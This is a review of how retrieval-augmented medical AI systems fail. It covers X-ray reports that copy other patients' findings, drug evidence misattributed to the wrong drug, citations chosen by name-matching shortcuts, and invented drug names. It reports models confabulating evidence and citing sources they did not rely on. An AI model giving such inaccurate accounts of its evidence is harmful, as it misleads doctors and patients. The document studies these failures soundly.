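
S(d) = sim(d, H⁺) − λ · sim(d, H⁻)

The weight λ sets the size of the penalty for resembling the wrong answer, and is normally 1. Suppose a passage about the true disease has a similarity of 0.80 to H⁺ and 0.60 to H⁻. A passage about a look-alike disease has similarities of 0.82 and 0.85. A search with H⁺ alone would rank the look-alike first. With the penalty, the scores are 0.20 and −0.03, and the correct passage wins. (These numbers are made up.)

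One test question described a man with symptoms of Parkinson's disease who improved after taking an antiviral drug, and asked which drug it was. The answer is amantadine, which doctors first used against viruses and later for Parkinson's. Searching with H⁺ alone mostly found reports of drugs that had caused similar symptoms, and the model chose ribavirin, a better-known antiviral. Subtracting the wrong hypothesis, which described a viral brain infection, brought up passages that explained amantadine's two uses, and the model answered correctly.

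The hypothesis H⁺ does not have to be true for the search to work. In a question about tamoxifen, a breast cancer drug, H⁺ contained the false claim that the drug weakens bones in postmenopausal women. The search still found the right evidence about blood clots, because H⁻ had steered it away from the many reports of uterine bleeding. The system uses the hypotheses only to search, so it never passed the false claim to the model that writes the answer.

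Kim, Kim and colleagues tested the method on two sets of exam questions and one set of yes-or-no research questions, with five passages per question. The table shows average accuracy across the three sets.

| Answering model | Ordinary RAG | Contrastive hypothesis retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.0% | 61.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.9% | 68.1% |

The contrastive method also beat four other methods that use model-written text to improve the search. One of these, HyDE, searches with hypothetical answer documents but has no penalty for look-alikes. In 587 cases, the contrastive method led to a correct answer and HyDE did not. The two methods' top five passages had no overlap in 85.2% of those cases, so the penalty changed which passages were retrieved, not just their order.

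The method can fail when the right and wrong answers are too closely related. For one question about IL-4, an immune signalling protein, H⁻ described a similar protein, IL-13. Papers often discuss the two together, so the penalty lowered the ranking of good evidence about IL-4, and the model chose IL-13. Such overlap accounted for about 23% of the method's failures.

To reduce it, the researchers made the penalty weight, λ, shrink as the two hypotheses became more alike. In the simplest version, λ is 1 minus their cosine similarity, so a similarity of 0.9 gives a λ of 0.1. The best version raised Llama's average from 55.0% to 59.8%.

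It is less clear whether the method gives better answers than no retrieval, which the study did not test. In *From Retrieval to Generation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5-7B scored 62.4% without passages on MedQA, one of the same exam sets. The model scored 49.2% with contrastive hypothesis retrieval in the study of that method. The two teams used different prompts, so the scores are not directly comparable, but some of the method's gains may only recover accuracy lost to ordinary search.

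The test also made the hypotheses easier to write than they would be in a clinic. The model that wrote them was given four answer options, one of them correct, which a doctor's question would not include. It also had 72 billion parameters, far more than the models that answered the questions.

### Filtering passages and rewriting the question

Kim, Sohn and colleagues tried two simpler fixes. One was a filter that removes irrelevant passages before they reach the model. To build it, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on the experts' judgments of 3,200 question-passage pairs. In cross-validation, 59% of the passages the filter kept were relevant, and it kept 66% of all the relevant ones.

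For the average question, this filter would keep about four of the 16 passages, of which 2.3 would be relevant. That is a much higher share than in the original 16, but the filter would lose 1.2 of the 3.5 relevant passages. GPT-4o without special training was more selective. About 70% of the passages it kept were relevant, but it discarded two-thirds of the relevant ones.

The other fix was to rewrite the question. The model first answers the question step by step, and the system then searches with that answer instead of the original wording. This can remove incidental details from a long case or add medical terms that a short question lacks. On MedQA, it raised the share of relevant passages among the 256 retrieved per question from 13% to 32%. However, the trained filter judged which passages were relevant, and it is often wrong.

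The table shows Llama's percentage accuracy on five sets of exam questions with k = 16.

| Question set | No retrieval | Ordinary RAG | Filtering | Rewriting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 76.2 |
| MMLU (medical) | 73.8 | 76.4 | 75.8 | 79.2 | 78.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (medical) | 62.0 | 58.3 | 58.3 | 62.8 | 62.8 |
| MedMCQA | 52.8 | 57.8 | 63.6 | 60.4 | 62.2 |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6 | 16.2 | 18.4 | 17.6 | 20.6 |

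Using both repairs beat ordinary RAG on every set, although one repair alone sometimes did slightly better than both together. The benefit was clearest on MedQA, where ordinary retrieval lowered accuracy but retrieval with the repairs raised it nine points above the score with no retrieval.

The study's headline gains of 12 points on MedMCQA and 8.2 on MedXpertQA compare the repaired system with no retrieval, using the best value of k, the number of passages retrieved. On MedMCQA, ordinary RAG with the same 32 passages scored 9.2 points higher than no retrieval, so the repairs added only 2.8.

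GPT-4o gained less from the combined repairs. Its accuracy rose by up to 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA, but did not improve on the other three sets, where it already scored between 86% and 93% without retrieval. Kim, Sohn and colleagues suggest using a small validation set to decide whether a strong model needs retrieval.

Both repairs can also introduce errors. *Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering* (2026) classified the mistakes of a newer system that searches several times and filters the results. On MedQA, about 36% of its errors occurred because no relevant page reached the top 100. In another 20%, the search found a relevant page but the filter removed it, and in 15% a rewritten query was off topic.

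Kim, Sohn and colleagues tested the repairs only for accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The experts did not grade any written answers from the repaired system, so the study does not show whether the repairs reduce false statements, omissions or invented references.

### Filling the gaps with model-written text

Neither filtering nor rewriting can find a fact that the collection does not contain. The system could then decline to answer, but Li and colleagues' MedRGAG instead has a language model write the missing material.

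MedRGAG first retrieves five passages from medical textbooks and Wikipedia. GPT-4o-mini summarises what is useful in each passage, or marks it as useless, and then names three important pieces of knowledge that are still missing. Llama-3.1-8B writes a short background document about each missing piece and two more about the question as a whole. GPT-4o-mini chooses up to five of the ten documents, and a third model reads them and answers the question.

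MedRGAG scored an average of 70.6% across five question sets and three answering models, compared with 61.5% for the models alone and 62.9% for MedRAG, a widely used medical RAG system. Li and colleagues describe the improvement over MedRAG as 12.5%, which is a relative increase of about 7.8 percentage points.

Most of the gain came from text the models wrote. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MedQA with parts of the system removed.

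| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B alone | 62.4% |
| MedRGAG without the written documents | 63.5% |
| MedRGAG without the retrieved passages | 72.9% |
| Full MedRGAG | 75.6% |

Removing the retrieved passages lowered the score by less than three points, while removing the model-written documents lowered it by 12. MedRGAG therefore mainly helps models use more of their parametric memory. That can work well for exams, which test established knowledge, but it gives up much of the reason for using RAG in medicine. The model-written documents have no source that a doctor can check, and they can be as out of date as the model that wrote them.

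Generated documents can also be wrong, and the answering model has little way of detecting this. Its prompt describes the documents as "retrieved or generated" but lists them all under the heading "Retrieved Documents". Llama-3.1-8B, which writes the generated documents, also produced the many unverifiable references in the study by Kim, Sohn and colleagues. Li and colleagues note that ranking models tend to rank generated text above retrieved text, so an invented document may displace a real one. Their selection step usually kept more of the retrieved passages than standard ranking models did, but not on MedQA.

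One example shows how an error could enter the evidence. A question asked which tumour a man with neurofibromatosis type 2, a genetic disorder, was at risk of developing. The correct answer was meningioma, and kidney cancer was one of the wrong options. GPT-4o-mini listed the risk of kidney cancer in this disorder as missing knowledge. Llama then wrote a document whose title linked kidney cancer to both this disorder and a different syndrome that does cause it, and the system selected that document as evidence. The answering model still chose meningioma, helped by a retrieved textbook passage that named the right tumour. If the search had missed that passage, the model would have had only generated text to correct the mistake.

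## Why do models copy or misattribute what they retrieve?

A search selects text because it resembles the question, and the model then tends to write as if that text were about the patient or drug in the question. The text may be accurate but about a different patient or drug. Automatic checks often miss these errors because each false statement has a real source.

### Findings copied from other patients

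*When Retrieval Hurts* (Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in chest X-ray reports. For each X-ray, the study's system found the three most similar X-rays from other patients and added the radiologists' reports on them to the prompt. Such reports can supply clinical context that a general-purpose model lacks.

LLaVA-1.5, a model that accepts images and text, wrote reports on 100 X-rays under three conditions. It received the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the three retrieved reports, or the X-ray with reports that the researchers chose to conflict with the diagnosis. A program called CheXbert then recorded which of 14 standard labels, such as pneumonia or fluid around the lungs, applied to each report.

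The researchers counted a finding as a retrieval-induced hallucination if it appeared in the model's report and in at least one retrieved report, but not in the radiologist's report on the same X-ray.

| | X-ray alone | With similar reports | With mismatched reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any unsupported finding | 32% | 80% | 98% |
| Unsupported finding that is also in a retrieved report | 0% | 76% | 98% |
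| Clinical F1 | 0.201 | 0.402 | 0.043 |

Clinical F1 measures how well the model's findings match the radiologist's, from 0 to 1. Ordinary retrieval doubled it, even though far more reports contained a false finding. LLaVA missed most of the real findings when it worked from the image alone. With other reports to copy from, it mentioned more findings, some correct and others false. In 55 of the 100 cases, retrieval recovered a real finding that the image-only report had missed. A developer who tracked only F1 would see a large improvement and miss the increase in false findings.

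LLaVA correctly reported no disease on one X-ray when given only the image. When it was also given similar reports, it added a lung lesion, and with mismatched reports it added six false findings.

The 0% for the X-ray alone follows from the definition, since the model had no retrieved reports to copy. It is a poor baseline because a model could invent a common finding that matches a retrieved report by chance. To estimate how often this happens, Idoko and colleagues compared the image-only reports with the reports that the search would have supplied, and found coincidental matches in 18% of cases.

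The true chance rate with retrieval may be higher, because retrieval led the model to name more findings, giving it more opportunities to match. Of the 32 image-only reports with an unsupported finding, 18 matched by luck. If the same proportion of the 80 reports in the ordinary retrieval condition had matched by luck, the rate would be 45%, still well below 76%.

The wording of the reports is stronger evidence of copying. With ordinary retrieval, 95% of the model's reports contained a run of at least eight words that appeared in a retrieved report but not in the radiologist's. None of the image-only reports did. The longest run in a report was typically 17 words, and in one case 70.

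Some of the copied text described another patient's body or medical history, including "right breast is absent" and a sentence giving the position of a catheter near the heart. CheXbert has no label for a missing breast, so the 76% figure excludes errors like that one.

### Why healthy patients got abnormal reports

Of the 100 X-rays, 28 had no disease label. For 24 of those 28, at least one of the three retrieved reports described disease. The search compared embeddings of the images, and Idoko and colleagues argue that these embeddings mostly reflect anatomy and how the technician took the picture. X-rays of two people of similar build, taken from the same angle, can have very similar embeddings even if only one person has pneumonia.

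The mix of cases in the collection probably mattered too. If 72% of the stored X-rays were abnormal, as in the test set, three reports picked at random would all be normal only 2% of the time (0.28³). The search returned three normal reports for four of the 28 normal X-rays, or 14%, which is better than chance, but it had few normal reports to find. Idoko and colleagues recommend that hospitals pay attention to the balance of normal cases in their collections, since a false finding can send a healthy patient for unnecessary scans and referrals.

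Discarding reports with low similarity scores would not have solved the problem here. The best match had an average similarity of 0.944 when retrieval led to a false finding and 0.941 when it did not. When the researchers divided the X-rays into four equal groups, from the least to the most similar best match, the rates of retrieval-induced hallucination were 80%, 80%, 60% and 84%. The search model gave nearly everything a high similarity score, with all the best matches between 0.860 and 0.979.

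Filtering by diagnosis looked much better. The researchers measured the overlap between the findings in the X-ray, T, and those in a retrieved report, L:

J = (findings in both T and L) / (findings in either T or L)

If an X-ray shows an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs, and a report lists the fluid and pneumonia, they share one of three findings, so J is 0.33. The table shows what different filters would leave in the prompt per X-ray, on average.

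| Reports kept | Number of reports | False findings available to copy | Real findings covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 3.00 | 2.18 | 60% |
| The most similar one | 1.00 | 0.99 | 33% |
| J of at least 0.2 | 1.42 | 0.84 | 60% |
| J of at least 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 47% |

Requiring a J of at least 0.2 removed 61% of the false findings without reducing coverage of the real ones. However, this result is partly built into the test, because a filter that keeps reports that agree with the correct diagnosis necessarily removes disagreement, and removing a report that shares no findings with the X-ray cannot reduce coverage.

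The filter also used the true diagnoses, which a working system would not have. When the researchers replaced them with the findings from LLaVA's image-only report, coverage fell to 16% because LLaVA had missed so many findings. They suggest using a separate X-ray classifier but did not test one. They also did not generate new reports from the filtered evidence, so it is unclear how many false findings the filter would have prevented.

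The study was small, with 100 X-rays from only 27 patients. LLaVA-1.5 is a general-purpose model from 2023 with 7 billion parameters, and a newer model or one trained in radiology might copy much less, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. But a better writing model would still receive the same reports from the search, and it would have to detect which retrieved findings are missing from the image and leave them out.

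### Evidence about the wrong drug

Models make the same kind of error with drugs. Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026), in *Deceptive Grounding*, studied answers that present clinical evidence about one drug as if it concerned the drug in the question. They call this deceptive grounding because the answer appears to rest on real documents. The term does not imply that the model intends to deceive.

Suppose a doctor asks whether drug A keeps patients with heart failure out of hospital. The search returns a general description of drug A and a trial of drug B, which belongs to the same class. The model answers, "Drug A is an option for these patients. In a large trial, treatment reduced hospital admissions by 21%." The trial and the number are real, but nobody in the trial took drug A. (This example is made up.)

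Caruzzo and colleagues tested 13 models in a controlled benchmark. Under the hardest conditions, the rate of deceptive grounding ranged from 8% to 87% depending on the model. It reached 86.7% in models with extra medical training, and the researchers conclude that specialisation made the problem worse. A hospital therefore should not assume that a medical model is safer in this respect.

Conditions in ordinary use are less extreme. In a deployed RAG system, Caruzzo and colleagues found deceptive grounding for 7.8% of 740 drug–disease pairs, with a rate of 13.6% for recently approved drugs. New drugs have fewer published studies, so the search probably fills more of the top k with evidence about older drugs. The model has also learned less about new drugs in training, which makes it harder to detect that a result belongs to a different drug.

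To find out what caused the errors, the researchers removed the drug-specific clinical evidence from the retrieved documents. Misattribution disappeared. The models still failed, but every failure was now a confabulation, in which the model made up evidence.

The first part of this result is unsurprising, since a model cannot misattribute a trial result that it never receives. The second part is more informative. If the other drug's evidence had simply confused the models, removing it should have led to better answers or more admissions that evidence was missing. Instead, the models failed in a different way. Caruzzo and colleagues conclude that the same trigger leads to both kinds of failure. A likely trigger is a question that the documents don't answer, combined with a model that answers anyway.

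Removing passages about the wrong drug can prevent misattribution, but the model also needs to decline to answer when nothing useful remains. Otherwise, instead of attributing a real result about drug B to drug A, it may invent a result about drug A or even name a drug that does not exist.

### Keeping facts attached to the right name

Even when the prompt contains the right evidence, the model has to keep track of which fact belongs to which drug, a task researchers call binding. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied binding in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using prompts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" They copied parts of each model's internal state from one prompt into another and observed how the answer changed.

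The models combined three methods to find the answer, using the pair's position in the list, the word paired with the answer, and a direct internal pointer to the answer. In lists of 20 groups, position largely determined the answer at the beginning and end, but it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle, where the position signal blurred into neighbouring entries. The other two methods compensated for much of this.

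A prompt with several trial summaries is a little like such a list. If the position signal is blurred and the summaries describe similar drugs in similar words, a model could plausibly take a result from a neighbouring summary. But Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not test medical text, and their lists were much simpler than a set of trial reports.

A model can also hold the correct pairing internally and still give the wrong answer. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave 16 open models a list of eight random pairs, followed by 64 random tokens, and then asked about one pair. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to read the answer from the model's internal state. When a model answered incorrectly, the probe recovered the right pairing about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for a random guess among the eight.

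The researchers then used the probe to correct the models as they ran. When the probe's reading differed from a model's answer, they shifted the model's internal state towards that reading. This raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points across eight models, but it sometimes turned a correct answer into a wrong one. It also requires access to the model's internal state, which hospitals do not have when they use a commercial model over the internet.

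Larger models do well on such simple tasks. Qwen2.5-14B, the largest that Ravulapalli and colleagues tested, answered 97.9% correctly. *Slot Machines* (2026) suggests that newer frontier models may have developed more sophisticated ways of binding facts to names.

Models can still act on the wrong item when several are plausible. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) tested models that use software to send emails, change calendars and delete files. The models never chose the wrong tool, but every model family sometimes applied the right tool to the wrong target, such as emailing the wrong Alex. Some requests were ambiguous, so the model should have asked for clarification. A question about a specific drug is usually clearer, but the search may return evidence only about several closely related drugs.

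### How models choose their citations

In many RAG systems, the model writes citation markers one token at a time, like the rest of its text. It can answer from parametric memory and then attach a document that seems to fit, so a citation may not show where the model found its answer.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B to see how it decides whether to cite. They asked simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an unrelated document. They then copied internal activity from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more or less likely to start a citation.

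The model's decision to cite a document depended heavily on whether a name in the question also appeared in the document, and less on the model's internal representation of the answer. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model may choose citations through a shortcut that runs alongside the process that produces the answer. Strengthening the parts of the model involved in citing by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations. Weakening a related set of parts by 40% removed 9 of 13 incorrect citations.

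Matching names worked well in this test because the unrelated documents were about other subjects. It is less reliable in medicine, where a report on a trial of drug B may mention drug A many times as the comparison treatment, or once in the introduction. A model that relies on matching names could cite the report for a claim about drug A that the trial never examined. The experiment covered only one small model and single-fact questions, so it is unclear how much larger models use the same shortcut.

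*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) reports similar behaviour in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained specifically for RAG. The researchers took short phrases that the model had cited in its answers, added them to the end of other documents, and asked the same questions again. In one case, they added "Carl Weathers" to a document about a 1974 speech by Richard Nixon, and the model cited that document as a source for who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*.

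| Where the researchers added the phrase | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

These percentages cover only the cases where the model repeated the original phrase in its new answer. Wallat and colleagues describe up to 57% of citations as unfaithful, but that figure measures how often the model cited a planted phrase, which ordinary documents don't contain. The added phrase may also have made more sense in a document on a related topic. The 12% for random documents is lower but easier to interpret, since a speech by Nixon has no bearing on who acted in *Rocky*.

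Models also tend to favour popular papers when choosing what to cite. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) gave 11 models from three companies random sets of 30 real papers and let each model cite up to ten. The most popular tenth of papers received 23–30% of the citations, compared with 15.6% expected by chance. The models largely favoured the same papers, while eight human experts showed no comparable shared preference. A second model may therefore be a less independent check on another model's choice of evidence than a designer would hope.

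Models also seem to have learned from Wikipedia when to add a citation. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) found that nearly all the models it tested were much more likely than people to select sentences for citation if Wikipedia editors had marked them "Citation needed".

### Why the usual checks miss misattribution

In the heart failure example, the answer about drug A would pass most of the checks that developers use.

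| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the cited document exist? | Yes |
| Did the search retrieve it? | Yes |
| Does it report a 21% reduction in hospital admissions? | Yes |
| Did the patients in the trial take drug A? | No |

Caruzzo and colleagues found that answers based on documents about the wrong drug can score almost perfectly for faithfulness, with no hallucinations detected and only real citations. The standard checks test whether a document supports a statement, but don't separately test whether the document is about the right drug.

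The checks can miss misattributions partly because they examine too little text. Wallat and colleagues distinguish between a statement, the short text attached to a citation, and the underlying claim, which includes the context needed to understand it. Cited statements in Command R+'s answers had a median length of four tokens. In the drug example, the trial of drug B supports the statement "reduced hospital admissions by 21%", but not the underlying claim that drug A reduced them by that amount.

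A careful check of the full claim should catch this error if the passage names drug B. The check may miss it if the passage refers only to "the study drug" or "the treatment group" and the drug's name is in a heading that ended up elsewhere when the document was split.

Checking whether the model used its sources would not solve the problem either. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) defines a false attribution as the model saying it relied on a source that had no influence on its answer. In the heart failure example, the trial of drug B did influence the answer, so the model would be correct to list it, even though what the answer says about the trial is wrong.

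*The Hallucination Dependence Index* compares a clinical model's answers to identical prompts with different evidence, and measures how much the evidence reduces hallucination. Unlike a single score for supported claims, this can distinguish a model that uses the evidence from one that could answer without it. But even a model that relies closely on the evidence can attribute it to the wrong drug.

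Caruzzo and colleagues therefore propose an entity check that directly tests whether the cited evidence applies to the drug in the question. The check caught 98.7% of misattributing answers (its recall), and 97.0% of the answers it flagged were misattributing (its precision). They estimated these figures from human judgments, weighted to represent the full set of answers. If the same rates applied to the 740 drug–disease pairs, the check would catch about 57 of the 58 misattributions and raise about two false alarms.

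That is a very good result for a narrow task. Caruzzo and colleagues reported in July 2026 that no existing evaluation framework included such a check. The check would still miss other kinds of misattribution. Evidence about the right drug can come from the wrong patients, such as adults when the question is about a child, or from a different disease. A developer would have to check the patient group and the disease as well.

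A system also needs a way to present evidence about related drugs accurately. When no trial of drug A exists, a doctor may want to know that drug B worked. It is accurate to say "A trial of drug B, which belongs to the same class, found a 21% reduction." If the answer doesn't say that the trial tested drug B, it misattributes the result to drug A.

### When every sentence is accurate

An answer can also mislead even if it matches all its evidence to the right drug and patient. In *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested two systems that summarise and cite web pages, Google's AI Overview and Perplexity, on 178 health queries. They used GPT-4o to judge what the answers mentioned and checked a sample of its judgments.

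| What the answer mentioned | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| That a diagnosis is disputed, when the query was its name | 100% | 100% |
| That a diagnosis is disputed, when the query asked for its symptoms | 56% | 69% |
| How common a procedure's complications are | 4% | 5% |
| The benefits of the procedure, when the query asked about complications | 6% | 10% |

The first two rows cover 13 diagnoses that are controversial in the medical literature. Both systems had access to information about the controversy, because they always mentioned it when the query was only the name of the diagnosis. But a person who searches for the symptoms probably already believes that the condition is real, and the systems were less likely to correct that belief.

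The wording of the query also changed which pages the systems used. Wong and colleagues asked the systems why each of 28 procedures was safe and then why it was dangerous. The overlap between the pages cited for the two questions, calculated like J above, was only 0.16 for Google and 0.31 for Perplexity. When both answers cited the same page, the systems drew on different parts of it.

Sometimes an accurate sentence left out a crucial condition. One answer said that many cancer patients choose to have both breasts removed for personal reasons, such as wanting to avoid the cancer returning. According to the source, the operation offers no preventive benefit over less invasive surgery except for high-risk patients with certain genetic mutations. A reader could easily conclude from the answer that the operation would help her.

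Another answer began with "yes" when asked whether antibiotics cause colon cancer, although the evidence showed only an association. A third described a rise in undiagnosed diabetes from 10.3% to 11.6% as a "significant increase". The source meant statistically significant, but many patients would read this as "large".

Some errors were closer to the misattribution in the drug studies. For queries about trans men, the systems sometimes gave information about trans patients assigned male at birth. The information may have been correct for those patients, but the queries were about a different group.

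Wong and colleagues argue that a medical system should consider why a patient is asking and what the patient is likely to conclude from the answer. They discuss the objection that a system should simply return what the user requests, because someone who asks about complications may already know the benefits, and unrequested information can make an answer harder to read. They reply that people tend to look for information that confirms their existing beliefs, and that researchers and clinicians have specialised tools.

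The objection is reasonable for benefits but weaker for complication rates. A list of possible complications is hard to use without knowing whether each affects one patient in ten or one in 10,000.

The study measured what the answers contained, not what patients understood or decided after reading them. Both search products have also changed since the researchers collected their data. Still, Wong and colleagues concede that an ordinary search engine was a better option than the systems they tested, because it sends patients to the original page, where the missing context is easier to find.

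## How does a model come to name a drug that does not exist?

A language model can make up a drug name when a question calls for one and the retrieved passages do not supply it. It can also repeat a false name from the user's question or from a false document that the search returned. In each case, the rest of the answer may be accurate and properly cited, which makes the false name hard to spot.

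### From question to invented name

The following example is made up, including the drug. A doctor asks, "Which gliptin can my patient take once a month?" Gliptins are tablets for type 2 diabetes whose generic names end in "-gliptin", as in sitagliptin. Suppose no monthly gliptin exists.

The question is phrased as a request for a product, which makes an answer containing a name more likely. The search returns three passages, on how gliptins work, their daily doses, and patients who forget their tablets. All are on topic, but none names a monthly drug or states that there isn't one.

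The model starts its answer with "The monthly option is", and the most natural continuation is a drug name. Models usually build uncommon names from several tokens. Suppose "mor" has a probability of 4% at this point, "va" has a probability of 30% after "mor", and "gliptin" has a probability of 90% after "morva". The probability of the whole name is

0.04 × 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.0108

or about 1%. That is low for any one name, but if 30 non-existent names were each this likely, the model would have about a one-in-three chance of writing one of them. Nothing in the basic process compares the finished word with a list of real drugs, although a designer can add such a check.

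A model can invent a drug name and take the rest of its answer from the retrieved passages. For example, it might write, "The monthly option is morvagliptin. Gliptins slow the breakdown of GLP-1, a hormone that helps the body release insulin." Morvagliptin does not exist, but the second sentence is true and its citation leads to a real document, so a doctor who checked only that citation would find nothing wrong.

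*SoK* (2026), a survey of RAG systems that direct their own searches, lists on-topic but insufficient passages as one reason hallucinations persist despite retrieval. It also warns that systems that search repeatedly can build on their own errors. In the gliptin example, such a system might search for "morvagliptin" next. The search would probably return passages about drugs with similar names, and the model could then give the invented drug a real drug's dose.

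Caruzzo and colleagues saw the same tendency to fill gaps. When they removed the drug-specific evidence from retrieved documents, the models made up evidence instead.

### Why invented names sound real

Drug names are unusually easy to imitate because many have standard endings, which the World Health Organization assigns to indicate a drug's class. A name ending in "-cillin", for example, suggests an antibiotic related to penicillin. A model can learn this link from common drugs and apply it to a word it has never encountered.

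*What's in a Name?* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 653 real drugs and two false names for each. One false name kept the part that signals the drug's class, usually the ending, and the other replaced it with nonsense. For example, ampicillin became "dimicillin" and "dimiglimto". Ten models answered questions about the names without retrieval.

The models accepted names like "dimicillin" more readily than names like "dimiglimto". In a multiple-choice test, they often picked the drug class that the name's ending implied, even though "non-existent drug" was one of the options. Larger models did this more often than smaller ones, probably because they had learned the naming system better.

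Two models with extra medical training did worst on open questions, such as whether a drug works for a certain condition. They often accepted even invented names that lacked a real drug-name ending. Asking models to reason step by step generally made them more cautious but slightly worse at recognising real drugs.

The researchers also examined 70 answers that treated a fictitious drug as real:

| Claims in the answer | Answers |
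|---|---|
| All traceable to real drugs | 22 |
| Some traceable to real drugs | 33 |
| None traceable to real drugs | 15 |

Nearly four in five answers therefore contained information about a real drug. When a model invents a name, it often attaches evidence about a real drug to it, so a doctor who looked up the described mechanism or side effects might well find them in a textbook.

The models' explanations rarely showed that they were guessing. In a smaller test, three models chose the drug class implied by the ending of a false drug name 109 times, but only 22 of their explanations mentioned the ending.

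The same shortcut can cause errors about real drugs. One of the models, OLMo-3-7B, tended to rely more on the ending of a drug's name in multiple-choice answers when the drug appeared less often in its training data, although the correlation was weak (about −0.2). When asked about seliciclib, it described the targets and trials of other drugs ending in "-ciclib".

These experiments show that a familiar ending can lead a model to accept a false name. The researchers supplied every name, so the experiments do not measure how often models invent such names themselves. A model that invents a name goes from a drug class to a plausible word instead of the reverse, but it probably relies on the same associations.

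### When the model supplies the name

Current models still make up drug ingredients. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) tested four models on reading Indian outpatient prescriptions and counted the medication details they fabricated. It did not test retrieval. The rates per run below are each model's counts divided by about 600 runs.

| Model | Fabricated medication details | Per run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 600 | 1.0 |
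| Claude Opus 5 | 549 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 530 | 0.9 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 446 | 0.7 |

Most of these errors involved a drug's generic name, which the prescriptions never included and the models had to infer. This resembles the gliptin example, except that the model supplies a name to fill a blank field in a form rather than to answer a doctor's question.

The models added an invented ingredient to a real entry more often than they made up a whole drug. The totals combine both errors, so they overstate how often the models named a completely non-existent drug.

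Two older results also suggest that models tend to invent details where their knowledge is limited. Henry, Xu and colleagues, in *Large language models management of medications*, found that GPT-4o made up an average of 1.14 formulations per real drug. A formulation is the form in which a manufacturer supplies a drug, such as a tablet or an injection. In *A comparative study of the performance of different large language models*, which used China's licensing exam for pharmacists, several models made up drug names, doses or side effects when answering obscure questions. Neither result isolates the effect of retrieval.

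### When the user supplies the name

A doctor may misspell a drug's name, or a patient may ask about an advertised product that never existed. In either case, the model's prompt contains a false name before the search begins.

*Drug or Pokémon?* (Henry, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could detect fabricated medications. Mo and colleagues cite it as showing that models mistook Pokémon names in medication lists for real drugs, but they don't give error rates or say whether the models could search for the names. Their summary suggests that a name doesn't always need a standard drug ending to be mistaken for a drug, since few Pokémon names have one. Appearing in a list of medications may have been enough.

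More detailed results are available for other kinds of false medical terms. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 fictional patient cases, each containing one fabricated laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. Physicians checked the cases. The researchers gave them to six models and counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the fabricated detail.

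They also tried a warning prompt, which, according to HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info*, told the models to use only clinically validated information and to acknowledge uncertainty instead of speculating. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) later tested GPT-5 on cases containing fabricated details. The table shows how often the models adopted or elaborated on these details in the two studies.

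| Model | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the original six | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o, the best of the six | 53% | 23% |
| GPT-5, in the later test | 65% | 8% |

Medical Economics (2025) reports that the worst of the original six models, a smaller "distilled" version of DeepSeek, hallucinated in more than 80% of cases without a warning. Making the models' output less random did not significantly reduce hallucinations.

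Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* quotes a researcher as saying that the warning cut errors "nearly in half", but the reduction for the six models together was one third. The reduction for GPT-5 was much larger, although without the warning GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o. GPT-5 could apparently detect most of the false details but usually didn't flag them unless prompted to.

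*When helpfulness backfires* supports this interpretation. It found that models often comply with illogical requests about drugs even when they have the knowledge to identify the error. For example, a model that can match two names to the same drug may still comply with a request that treats them as different drugs.

The Mount Sinai results are only indirect evidence about RAG and invented drugs, because none of the fabricated details in the original study was a drug and the models apparently ran without retrieval. Mount Sinai lists retrieval tools among the things the team plans to test next, and the summary of the GPT-5 test describes no retrieval.

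Tests of this kind are easy to mark. As Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, point out, any substantive elaboration on something that does not exist is unsupported by design. *HalluLens* (2025), a general benchmark that includes invented medicine names, uses a simple measure of these errors:

false acceptance rate = answers that treat a non-existent thing as real ÷ all questions about non-existent things

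A low hallucination rate is not enough to show that a model is useful. A model that flagged every unfamiliar term as fake would score perfectly, but it would also reject rare diseases and new drugs. Tests of a warning prompt should therefore include real but uncommon terms.

How researchers ask the question also matters. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* gave 57 models 200 made-up microbe names and explicitly allowed them to answer "NA" if they did not know the species. The models answered from their own knowledge, without retrieved documents. They wrongly classified the made-up species in 33.6% of answers overall, ranging from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for Llama-3.2-3B.

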